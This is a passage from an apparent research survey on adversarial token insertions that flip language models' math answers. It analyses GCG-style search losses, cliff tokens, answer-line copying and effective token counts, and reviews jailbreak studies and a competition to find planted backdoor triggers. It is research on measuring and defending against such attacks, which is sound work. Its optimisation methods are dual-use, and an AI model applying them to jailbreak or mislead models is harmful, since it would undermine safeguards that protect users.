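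The simplest substitute leaves out the reasoning and applies the token-forcing loss to "The answer is 42." at the start of the reply. If the search fully succeeds, the model answers without reasoning first, and skipping the reasoning can itself cause mistakes. If the model reasons anyway, the search has optimised for a reply that the model never gives, and the attack works only if an early preference for 42 persists through everything the model writes afterwards.

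An attack's effect on the answer sometimes survives the reasoning. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made barely visible changes to images to raise the probability of a wrong answer immediately after the question, before any reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes out its reasoning, fell from 42–73% to 9–18% across three sets of visual questions. However, these were not math problems, and adjusting every pixel gives an attacker far more control than choosing a few tokens.

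A closer substitute is to sample one solution, cut off its answer, append the target and compute the target's loss after that fixed text. This still takes one forward pass, and the search can still use gradients. But the model wrote the fixed reasoning in response to an earlier version of the inserted tokens, and it might write something else after a few of them change. Sampling new reasoning every few steps reduces this mismatch. A correct solution also tends to state the correct answer before its final line, so the search has to find tokens that make the model contradict what it has just written.

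The attacker can instead start from a solution that reaches the wrong answer and include its reasoning tokens in the loss. The search then looks for an insertion that makes the model write that exact solution, which is much stricter than necessary. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Solutions ending in the target answer could together have a probability of 30% even if each one is that unlikely.

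The third option is to let the model write complete solutions and count how many end in the target. With $N$ samples, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y^{(n)} = y]$$

where $y^{(n)}$ is the answer in sample $n$. This measures the right quantity, but with noise. At $N = 64$ and a true rate of 6.9%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. A jump to 30.5% would be obvious, but the search would miss an improvement to 8%, and small improvements are what a step-by-step search lives on. Testing 512 swaps per step with 64 samples each would take 32,768 full solutions per step. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, did sampling of this kind to study errors: they ran 64 continuations from each token position in 1,610 solutions, which took 4,047 hours on A100 processors.

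Samples can also supply a gradient, because the probabilities are differentiable even though the sampled words are not:

$$\nabla p(y \mid q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[p(y\mid q,x,r)\,\big(\nabla \log p(r\mid q,x) + \nabla \log p(y\mid q,x,r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the embeddings of the inserted tokens, and the average runs over reasoning the model writes for the current insertion. The $\log p(r \mid q,x)$ term favours insertions that make reasoning that leads to the target more common, and the $\log p(y \mid q,x,r)$ term favours insertions that make the target more likely after that reasoning. Each sample of reasoning is weighted by its chance of ending in the target, so a batch in which none leads to the target gives almost no guidance. If the target comes up once in 1,000 solutions, 64 samples will miss it 94% of the time. An untargeted attack is easier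 to start because the search can track how often the answer is still correct.

An experiment with limited compute could search with one of the losses that are faster to compute, then test the tokens it finds on complete solutions. If the answers don't change, there may be no short insertion that changes them, or the search may have chosen the wrong tokens because it used that loss.

### Single tokens that decide a solution

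A short insertion is more likely to change the answer if the solution depends on a few choices than if the model would have to go wrong in many places. Ko and colleagues looked for such choices in seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They took one solution per problem from GSM1K (a set of grade-school problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2025, and estimated the chance of a correct final answer after each token. A cliff token is one where this chance falls by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, a total of 18 to 24 points.

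In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the distinct prime divisors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. While factorising, it wrote 7 where it should have written 3. Most continuations from that point failed, and the model answered 22 instead of 25.

To test whether these tokens cause the failures, Ko and colleagues took wrong solutions with at least one cliff and restarted them at the first one. When Llama-3.1-8B continued from just before the cliff on GSM1K, 60% of new attempts were correct, compared with 23% when the cliff token was kept. The detection rule must raise some false alarms, because noise alone would flag roughly one position in 300 if a solution's true chance of success stayed at one half throughout. These false alarms can't explain the 37-point gap, which was measured in new samples.

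Models often recover after a cliff. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. In a solution to the first AIME 2025 problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, though neither token was the arithmetic error itself. The chance rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. An insertion that causes a cliff may therefore also have to keep the model from checking its work.

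The influence needed to change a model's choice at a cliff token depends on how close that choice is. Of Llama-3.1-8B's cliff tokens, 53% were not the model's top choice but were picked by random sampling. For Qwen3-8B that share was 18%, and the model chose another 48% with near certainty. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a shift of about 0.2 in the difference between their scores reverses their order. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the shift has to be about 4.6. A distant prompt token with weak influence could plausibly reverse a close choice, but is unlikely to reverse a near-certain one.

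A token can affect text that comes long after it. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small models trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The models' reasoning usually starts with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and it tends to be much longer after "Okay" or "Alright". The researchers replaced the first token of a solution, kept the next 199, and let the model continue from there.

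| Benchmark and model | Original first word | New first word | Remaining tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | Okay or Alright | To | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | To or First | Okay | 47 → 235 | 54.5% → 56.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen-1.5B | Okay or Alright | To | 3,343 → 1,968 | 78.5% → 76.4% |
| MATH-500, Llama-8B | To or First | Okay | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

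In the first row, changing one word 199 tokens back removed more than two-thirds of the remaining reasoning but barely changed accuracy. In terms of the sum, the edit changed how often the model writes each kind of reasoning, but long and short solutions on GSM8K usually reach the same answer, so an attacker gains little. Such an edit matters more for Llama-8B on MATH-500, especially early in the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues kept only 49 tokens after the first word, changing that word to "Okay" raised accuracy from 58.6% to 78.1%. An insertion that made such a model start with "To" might make it answer many more problems incorrectly, even without any wrong arithmetic in the prompt.

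The first word seems to directly influence a few later positions. With the text in between held fixed, the 10% of positions most sensitive to the first word accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference in next-token predictions. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first word at sensitive positions only, the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" solutions shrank by 51% to 96%. Every later position can also attend to the tokens in a prompt, so those tokens could act in the same way. But the models have learned to follow "Okay", a common opening, with long reasoning, and they may have no such association with a string of rare tokens.

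### Copying the last line

Some failures occur at the end of the reasoning. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and altered digits in the calculated results. They then gave several models the question along with the altered reasoning, which they introduced as the models' "previous thought". In one case they changed the product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication, wrote correct steps, and then gave the altered product.

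Cui and colleagues score the effect as $D_T/(2D_T - D_C)$, where $D_T$ is the number of altered digits and $D_C$ is the number of those that the model adopts. The score is 0.5 if the model adopts none and 1 if it adopts all of them. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. A warning that the earlier thinking was wrong lowered DeepSeek-R1's score only to 0.83. When they also forced its reply to begin by rejecting the earlier result, the score fell to 0.50.

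There were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 returned an empty answer on some of them, so its score appears to be based on three. It also returned empty answers when given its own unaltered reasoning, so the altered digits weren't the cause. Models resisted better when more digits were wrong. A single wrong digit in a 15-digit product is hard to spot without redoing the whole calculation, and the models often stopped checking early.

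The line that states the answer can explain results like these more simply than the idea that the last steps of a solution matter most. Solutions in GSM8K end with this line, so corrupting the ending also corrupts the stated answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B questions with finished solutions and asked for the answers. Errors in the last third of the solution reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did no harm. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest, errors in the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 76 before.

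Garcia also combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Solution in the prompt | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted steps, correct answer line | 95% | 99% |
| Correct steps, wrong answer line | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted steps, wrong answer line | 2% | 5% |

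Both models mostly copied the answer line, though correct steps made them somewhat less likely to copy a wrong one. In another test, where every step was correct and only the answer line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the wrong line given to the 7-billion-parameter model was more forceful than the one given to the two larger models. Cui and colleagues' altered digits still misled much larger models, perhaps because checking a long product takes more work than checking a small GSM8K answer against the steps.

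A few harmless words at the end of a solution can also change the recorded answer without changing the calculation. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", 94 of Qwen 2.5-7B's 100 answers were recorded with a minus sign. A different neutral sentence prevented most of these. Garcia regards the minus signs as a side effect of the wording, though some may be dashes that the grading program misread.

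These experiments give a model a finished solution to read. When models wrote their own solutions, Garcia found that the final answer was set early in fewer than 5% of cases, so an attacker can't assume the answer is set before the reasoning starts. The copying also makes the second substitute loss harder to lower, because fixed reasoning that states the correct answer makes the model much more likely to repeat it.

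### From edited reasoning to tokens in the prompt

Editing a solution is much easier than making a model write the edited version. Someone who replaces a 3 with a 7 in the reasoning guarantees that the 7 appears. If the model gives that 7 a probability of 1 in 1,000, an insertion has to raise its score (logit) by about 6.9 relative to the alternatives to give it an even chance. The insertion has to do this from far back in the prompt, and the model may never reach that position if the insertion has already changed the text before it. Cui and colleagues did put their altered digits in the prompt, but as part of a long, readable solution, which is very different from a few irrelevant tokens. All these edits show where a solution is vulnerable, but they don't prove that a short insertion can exploit the weakness.

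Chen and colleagues' experiments on text models come closer, because they put their adversarial text before the question and let the model write the rest. For Qwen3-0.6B, they swapped the reasoning between the clean and adversarial versions of each question and recorded the final answers. They did the same for latent reasoning models, which reason in a few internal vectors instead of words.

| Model | Clean question, clean reasoning | Clean question, adversarial reasoning | Adversarial question, clean reasoning | Adversarial question, adversarial reasoning |
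|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written reasoning) | 70.7% | 35.3% | 70.3% | 32.3% |
| CODI (latent) | 56.0% | 33.0% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| CoLaR (latent) | 27.3% | 1.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| RoT (latent) | 24.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The adversarial text lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy almost entirely by changing the reasoning the model wrote, $p(r \mid q,x)$. Accuracy fell by 38 points in total, and the adversarial reasoning still lowered it by 35 points after the adversarial text was removed from the question. With clean reasoning, the adversarial text had almost no effect, so it hardly changed how the model got from its reasoning to an answer. RoT's answers, by contrast, depended on the question and hardly at all on its reasoning vectors.

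Garcia's work implies a limit to the Qwen3 result. Written reasoning usually states the answer, so swapping the reasoning also gives the model a wrong number to copy, and the experiment can't show whether the wrong steps or the wrong last line changed the answer. Chen and colleagues also used two kinds of adversarial text, tokens found with GCG and irrelevant sentences containing a number, and the Qwen3 figures may not apply to both.

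Chen and colleagues used GCG to search for three or five tokens that raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer and lower that of the correct one, and counted any wrong answer as a success. Five tokens cut CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 3.9%. Models with written reasoning lost much less. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 40.7% to 25.3%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 77.3% to 61.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model a chance to correct an early error. But longer reasoning also makes the search harder, so the smaller losses may partly reflect a weaker attack. A latent model answers after about ten vectors, and gradients can pass through them to the prompt, whereas sampled words block that path.

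Numbers appeared in 70% of CODI's five-token insertions, compared with under 1% of Llama-3.2-1B's, so many of CODI's insertions weren't clearly irrelevant to the problem. But most of CODI's loss in accuracy didn't depend on numbers. Its accuracy still fell to 26.0% when the search could use only tokens without numbers, compared with 7.8% in an unrestricted search.

Inserted tokens can also corrupt the reasoning without changing the answer. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MATCHA, which searches for such cases in models that give the answer before the reasoning. It inserts random tokens throughout the question, adding a fifth to its length, and then uses gradients to replace some of them. The loss is designed to change the reasoning but preserve the answer, and a second language model rejects replacements that change the question's meaning. On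 GSM8K, MATCHA produced faulty reasoning with a correct answer for 4.0% of the problems that Qwen 2.5-7B had answered correctly, and for 17.9% of those that Mistral-7B had answered correctly.

In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. The model correctly answered 16, but its explanation then gave a total of 18 because it treated an inserted fragment as the name of a fourth child with 2 balloons. The language model that was supposed to reject changes in meaning had accepted this one.

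Jiang and colleagues interpret such cases as evidence that a model's answer and its reasoning are only loosely connected. That conclusion is weakened by the fact that the models wrote their answers first, so the reasoning that followed couldn't have produced them. When answering without reasoning first, the models also got only 9.9% to 24.8% of the problems right even with no adversarial tokens in the prompt, so the results cover only that minority of problems.

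MATCHA's search added little to the effect of random tokens. On Llama-3-8B, MATCHA produced a correct answer with faulty reasoning in 14.7% of cases, compared with 10.0% for random insertion. The inserted tokens also often changed the answer, although the loss was meant to keep it the same. The rates Jiang and colleagues report imply that 46% of previously correct answers became wrong with MATCHA and 41% with random tokens. The format used had no reasoning between the inserted tokens and the answer.

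## How many of the inserted tokens do the work?

Chen and colleagues cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K by inserting five tokens. Five is the nominal length, the number of positions their search could fill, but two of those tokens may have caused nearly all of the drop. The effective token count is the number of tokens that account for the effect. It matters because a one-token effect is much easier to trace through a model than a five-token one, and because two attacks of the same nominal length may depend on very different numbers of tokens.

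Researchers have not settled on a way to measure how many of the inserted tokens are responsible for a changed answer, and there seems to be no published count for math answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) has an "effective #" column in its tables for AIME, GSM8K and MATH, but its tokens change a judge model's verdicts, not a model's own answers to the problems. Several other measures are possible, and they can give very different results for the same insertion.

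### The length of the text a model receives

Typing an insertion as text can change its token count, because the tokeniser splits the text again, a step called retokenisation. A string can usually be split in many ways. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, gives an example with 784 possible splits under Llama 2's vocabulary. The tokeniser normally returns only one of them, the canonical tokenisation, regardless of which split the search found.

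If two of five inserted tokens merge, as "un" and "der" may, the typed insertion has four tokens. The count can also rise, because the tokeniser merges characters by fixed rules that don't always give the shortest split. An inserted character may merge with the full stop that ends the problem, which changes the problem's last token.

In one of their searches for *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) discarded every candidate that changed when converted to text and back. Researchers who don't use such a filter should report both the nominal length and the length after retokenisation, and test the attack again on the retokenised text. Someone who runs an open-weight model can feed it token IDs directly, in which case the nominal length is accurate.

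Soft tokens need to be counted separately from real tokens. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, varied the number of soft tokens in a math task and found that the trained vectors grew far larger than the embeddings of real tokens. One soft token may therefore have much more influence than one word, so an attack with three soft tokens is not meaningfully shorter than one with five real tokens.

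### Taking tokens away

Both lengths include tokens that do nothing. To find those, an experimenter can remove tokens and see whether the effect survives. Let $A$ be the set of inserted tokens, and let $E(S)$ be 1 if the effect survives when only the tokens in $S$ remain, and 0 if it doesn't. Two counts follow:

$$N_{\text{LOO}} = \sum_{i \in A}\big[1 - E(A \setminus \{i\})\big], \qquad N_{\min} = \min\{|S| : S \subseteq A,\; E(S) = 1\}$$

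The leave-one-out count $N_{\text{LOO}}$ is the number of inserted tokens that each destroy the effect when removed on their own. $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest subset of the inserted tokens that keeps the effect.

Both depend on what "the effect" means. For one problem, it could mean that the model still gives the attacker's number. For a universal trigger, it could mean that the flip rate stays above, say, 90% of its original value. Both also depend on how the tokens are removed. Deleting a token moves all later ones one position earlier and may cause its neighbours to merge. Replacing it keeps the positions fixed, but the replacement also has some influence, so the result should be averaged over several random replacements.

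Leave-one-out needs only $L$ tests for $L$ tokens. Finding the smallest sufficient subset for certain can take $2^L$ tests, which is 32 for five tokens and about a million for twenty. A faster method deletes tokens one by one for as long as the effect survives, but it can miss the smallest subset. For example, if token A is enough alone, and B and C are enough only together, deleting A first leaves B and C, and the method stops there.

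Each test on a math problem requires generating a whole solution, and a single solution under greedy decoding can be misleading. Removing any token may happen to reverse a close choice early in the reasoning and restore the clean answer. The token then looks indispensable, even though replacing it with almost anything might have kept the wrong answer. Sampling many solutions per test helps, but it requires much more generation. With 64 sampled solutions per test, leave-one-out on a 20-token insertion takes 1,344 solutions for one problem, including the 64 for the complete insertion.

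Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, avoid testing subsets by learning which positions matter. Each position $i$ gets a mask $p_i$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the token's embedding, and the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i, \qquad p_i = \sigma(m_i/\tau)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is the token-forcing loss, $m_i$ is an adjustable number, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how steep that function is. The added term is a small penalty for every open mask. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20 tokens, closing one mask completely reduces the penalty by 0.005, so it lowers the total loss only if the attack loss rises by less than that. The program deletes a token when its mask falls below a threshold and restores it if the deletion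 raises the loss.

Gradients can adjust all the masks at once, which makes the method fast, but the resulting count depends on $\lambda$ and the threshold. The search also keeps changing the remaining tokens while it prunes, so a neighbouring token can make up for a deleted one. The count therefore measures how short this search can make its insertion, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each token from a finished insertion.

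### From shares to an effective number

All these counts treat a token as either in or out. A finer measure gives each token a share of the effect. Suppose that removing each of five tokens in turn raises the loss on the attacker's answer by 1.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing by the total of 2.00 gives shares $w$ of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Two formulas, which ecologists also use to count species in a habitat, turn such shares into a single number:

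$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad N_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Big)$$

Both formulas give 5 when all five shares are equal and 1 when one token has the whole effect. For the shares above, the squares add up to 0.4342, so $N_2 = 2.3$. The entropy, which is the sum inside the exponential, is 1.058, so $N_1 = 2.9$. $N_1$ is higher because the entropy gives small shares more weight than squaring does. Neither formula is more correct, so researchers have to state which one they used.

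Even when the effective number is 2.3, two or three tokens may not be enough to change the answer. The two largest shares cover 85% of the rise in loss, but the model changes its answer only when some threshold is crossed, and crossing it may require the remaining 15%. The formulas also fail when a share is negative, which happens if removing a token makes the attack stronger. Setting negative shares to zero avoids this failure but hides the fact that the search kept a token that weakens the attack.

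### Tokens that work together

Interaction between tokens causes a more serious problem. If either of two tokens is enough to change the answer, removing just one doesn't restore the clean answer. The leave-one-out count is then 0, even though the insertion works and the smallest subset that changes the answer has one token. If the change requires both tokens, removing either one restores the clean answer, and both measures give 2.

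Shares can't be calculated from single removals in the either-or case, because every removal has zero effect. They can be calculated with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages the change each token makes when added, over every possible order of adding the tokens. With two tokens, each one contributes only when added first in the either-or case, and only when added last when the effect requires both. Each token is first in half the orders and last in the other half, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. The effective number is therefore 2 whether one token is enough or both are needed.

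| How the tokens interact | Leave-one-out | Smallest subset | $N_2$ from Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| A and B must both be present | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A must be present with B or C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A is enough, B blocks it, C undoes the block | 2 | 1 | None: B's share is negative |

A search that changes one token at a time could easily produce the last row, by accepting B for some other benefit and then finding a C that repairs the damage. GCG chooses each token to suit the ones already there, so interactions are probably common in the sequences it finds. The leave-one-out count and the smallest subset are most useful together. If the count is 0 and the smallest subset has one token, that token works alone but the others also work without it, so a filter that deletes a single token won't stop the attack.

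### What experiments have measured

The available measurements come from jailbreaks and from tasks in which a model has to reproduce a given sentence. Mu and colleagues added their masks, which remove tokens, to three search methods and attacked Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B with 50 harmful requests. They report the share of tokens removed, averaged over the three models.

| Search method | 20-token insertions | 30-token insertions |
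|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| I-GCG | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| AmpleGCG | 4.5% | 3.5% |

For GCG, pruning removed on average less than one token out of 20 and a little over two out of 30. In the most compressible case Mu and colleagues describe, it cut the sequence from 30 tokens to 18. Pruning hardly affected success, which averaged 77% with and without masks at 20 tokens and fell from 81% to 78% at 30. They present the result as evidence of redundancy, but more than nine-tenths of the tokens stayed, which is at least as good evidence that most of them are needed.

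The method is biased towards keeping tokens, though, because it allowed a deletion only if the loss did not rise, and a jailbreak can often still work at a somewhat higher loss. I-GCG also succeeds quickly, so the masks had few steps to prune tokens. Mu and colleagues offer this as the reason for I-GCG's low percentages on the smaller models. All the percentages are best read as lower bounds on the share of tokens that could be removed.

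In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran GCG for 1,000 steps to find 20 meaningless tokens that would make a chat model write a particular sentence. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic text, and an attack succeeded only if the reply contained the exact sentence. They then randomly removed, replaced or shuffled tokens in the successful prompts. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Shuffling at least four tokens broke over 95%.

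If the positions were a fair sample, a failure rate of 70% implies an average leave-one-out count of at least 14 out of 20. That average could still come from a mix of prompts in which every token matters and prompts in which few do. The figure for two changes is about what we would expect from the figure for one. If a prompt survives one change 30% of the time, and a second change is an independent risk of the same size, the prompt survives both 9% of the time.

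Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts, but Mu and colleagues found that punctuation tended to get low mask values. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because most of the prompts for Llama-2 contained punctuation, often several marks, and removing any two tokens was enough to break nine prompts in ten. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that punctuation has a special role.

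An average prompt shared about two of its 20 tokens with the target sentence, and the number of shared tokens had no significant relation to success. Copied words were therefore not the main reason the prompts worked. Some prompts contained words related to the sentences' source, such as "wiki" for sentences from Wikipedia, even though those sentences never included the word.

A math attack might tolerate more damage than this, because many differently worded solutions can end in a wrong number, whereas in Cherepanova and Zou's test one wrong word in the reply counted as a failure. It might also tolerate less, because the number comes after a long text in which small changes can accumulate. Leave-one-out tests on math insertions would show which is true. With greedy decoding, testing a 20-token insertion would take only 20 extra solutions.

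### Does the model need the tokens, or does the search?

An insertion can need all its tokens even if a much shorter one would have worked, so fragile prompts don't show that the models can only be steered with many tokens. The search chooses each token to fit the others, and the loss doesn't reward an insertion for still working after a token is removed. Stopping the search at its first success makes the insertion more fragile, because it is left barely over the threshold, where removing any token can push it back under.

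In Mu and colleagues' tests, masks could remove only 7.5% of a 30-token GCG insertion, yet ordinary GCG searches with 20 tokens succeeded almost as often as those with 30 (77% against 81%). With 50 requests per model, that gap could be chance. So the search did nearly as well when it started with a third fewer tokens, but few tokens could be removed once it had used them. Some of the tokens the masks removed may have been exclamation marks that the 30-token cases included as filler and the search never replaced.

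Longer insertions can even do worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the length in a random search against Gemma-7B, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. Success was highest at 25 tokens and lower for both shorter and longer insertions. Adding tokens gives the search more options, so the loss ought to fall, but beyond 25 tokens it rose on average. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of optimising more positions. At 60 tokens, the model also often started its reply as intended and then answered an unrelated request. A math insertion of that length could similarly draw the model away from the problem, which would produce a wrong answer, but not the specific one the attacker wanted.

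The 25 tokens in that experiment followed a long handwritten prompt. With that prompt, Gemma-7B complied with 20% of requests before any search, and random search raised this to 84%. Measuring the tokens' effect from zero would therefore include successes due to the handwritten text. The equivalent correction for math is a matched random control, which inserts the same number of random tokens and measures how many answers change.

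In other experiments, more tokens helped. When Cherepanova and Zou went from 20 tokens to 30, their success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. A whole sentence is a harder target than the single opening word that Andriushchenko and colleagues sought, and GCG uses gradients to guide its search over the extra positions. The best length evidently depends on the target and the search method as well as the model.

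Models with a planted weakness allow a cleaner test, because the tokens that work are known. For a 2024 competition, the organisers trained five versions of Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt ended in a secret trigger of 5 to 15 tokens. Entrants searched for triggers, and a reward model scored the replies, with lower scores for less safe text. On the fifth model, the average score was 1.94 with no trigger and −7.63 with the true one. The second-placed entry found a trigger that scored −7.26, while the third-placed entry reached only 0.42. Both entries attacked the same model, so a failed search may reveal little about the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues won with triggers of five tokens, the length that gave them the best results. They succeeded by first cutting the vocabulary to a few dozen or a few hundred suspicious tokens per model.

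*Claudini* provides similar evidence for ordinary models. Its task is to make a model output ten random tokens by inserting 15 tokens. This has a known solution, because 15 tokens can hold the ten targets and a short instruction to repeat them, so any remaining loss is due to the search. During development, the best of 25 tuned older methods ended at a loss of 1.41, and the agent's version 82 reached about a tenth of that with the same number of tokens.

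The available evidence suggests that much of the apparent need for tokens comes from the search, though it doesn't show how much of that need would remain with a perfect search. A direct test would add random deletions to the search, scoring each candidate by its average loss with one or two tokens missing. If that search finds insertions of the same length that survive deletions, the fragility came from GCG. If it and several different searches fail, the model is a more likely explanation.

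### How few tokens could be enough?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the question as one of control theory, the branch of engineering that asks which states a system can be driven into. An output $y$ is reachable from a text $x_0$ within $k$ tokens if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce it. Call the set of all such outputs $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and desired outputs if

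$$\Pr\{\,y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\,\} \le \epsilon$$

With $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, at least 95% of the desired outputs must be reachable with ten tokens or fewer. This measure is based on the shortest insertion that exists and doesn't identify which tokens matter in an insertion already found.

To estimate it, they took short passages from Wikipedia, put the prompt in front, and tried to make one chosen token the model's top prediction for what comes next. The program tried prompts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens and stopped at the first that worked. It used GCG from four tokens up, and for shorter prompts a greedy method that builds the prompt backwards. The results for Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

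| Desired next token | Reached with 10 tokens or fewer | Implied $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% | 0.028 |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 0.106 |
| Drawn evenly from all ranks, likeliest to least likely | 46.4% | 0.536 |

Some of the tokens in the top row were probably already the model's most likely output, so that row overstates the prompts' effect. The bottom row is more remarkable because nearly half of the arbitrary tokens were reachable, and a few of the model's least likely tokens became its most likely with four or fewer prompt tokens. Among the targets the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the number of prompt tokens required. The true reachable shares could be higher but not lower, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

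Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can do in a single self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. Part of the fixed text's contribution to the layer's output points away from the desired result. No prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel this part if its size exceeds $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of a prompt embedding. The limit grows in proportion to $k$, which fits the intuition that more tokens have more influence. But a full model has dozens of layers with other computations in between, and the theorem does not give the minimum number of tokens needed to produce any real answer.

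Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, counts bits instead. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, or about 15.6 bits for 50,000 entries. If an attacker has to choose $a$ tokens to dictate $t$ tokens of output, the attack resistance is

$$\chi = \frac{a \log_2 V}{t \log_2 V} = \frac{a}{t}$$

which is the number of input bits the attacker spends per bit of output. A resistance of 1 is the least that counting allows in general, because $V^a$ insertions cannot select among more than $V^a$ outputs.

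Fort measured how many input tokens must be replaced to make Pythia-70M, a very small model, produce a target output. The 40-token context and the targets were both random. Fort replaced the first $a$ tokens of the context, trying every vocabulary entry in each position. A 50% success rate required replacing 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. Fort averages these to $\chi \approx 8.3$ input tokens per output token.

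The two studies got surprisingly similar results for a single arbitrary target, with 46% success using ten tokens on Falcon-7B and 50% using 11.7 tokens on a model a hundred times smaller. This may be partly luck, since the contexts and the searches differed.

Fort also let the attacker adjust the activations that stand for a token, which are the numbers the model computes with. Each token in Pythia-70M has 512 activations of 16 bits each, so controlling one token's activations means controlling 8,192 bits. That was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens, each worth 15.6 bits. The resistance is therefore $8{,}192 / (24.2 \times 15.6) \approx 22$ bits of activations per bit of output, and it stayed between 15 and 25 for Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This attack is about 200 times stronger per position than choosing a real token, so counts of soft tokens and real tokens can't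 be compared directly. It is weaker per bit, which Fort finds natural because models are trained on tokens and never on arbitrary activations.

As an exercise, the figure of 8.3 input bits per output bit can be applied to an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers. Picking one of them takes 10 output bits, so the attacker needs 83 input bits, or a little over five tokens. Turning a right answer into a wrong one is a single yes-or-no choice, which would take about half a token. Counting alone would not rule out a one-token targeted attack, because there are 50,000 possible tokens and only 1,000 possible answers.

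We can't treat these numbers as predictions. The resistance of 8.3 comes from one tiny model and one greedy search, and *Claudini*'s results suggest that resistance can be much lower. At 8.3, forcing ten random tokens would take 83 input tokens, but *Claudini*'s strongest searches came close to doing it on Qwen-2.5-7B with 15, a resistance of about 1.5. The bit count also treats all outputs as equally hard to force, while a math model may already give one wrong answer a probability of 20% and another almost none.

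### From the next token to a reasoned answer

Bhargava and colleagues read the model's output immediately after the prompt and the fixed text. Their definitions allow for a later reading, and they note that chain of thought fits the framework, but they leave experiments on it to future work. When a model reasons before answering, the next token is something like "To" or "Let", so an attacker who controls that token chooses the first word of the solution. Liu and colleagues showed that a different first word can shorten the reasoning by two-thirds with little change in accuracy.

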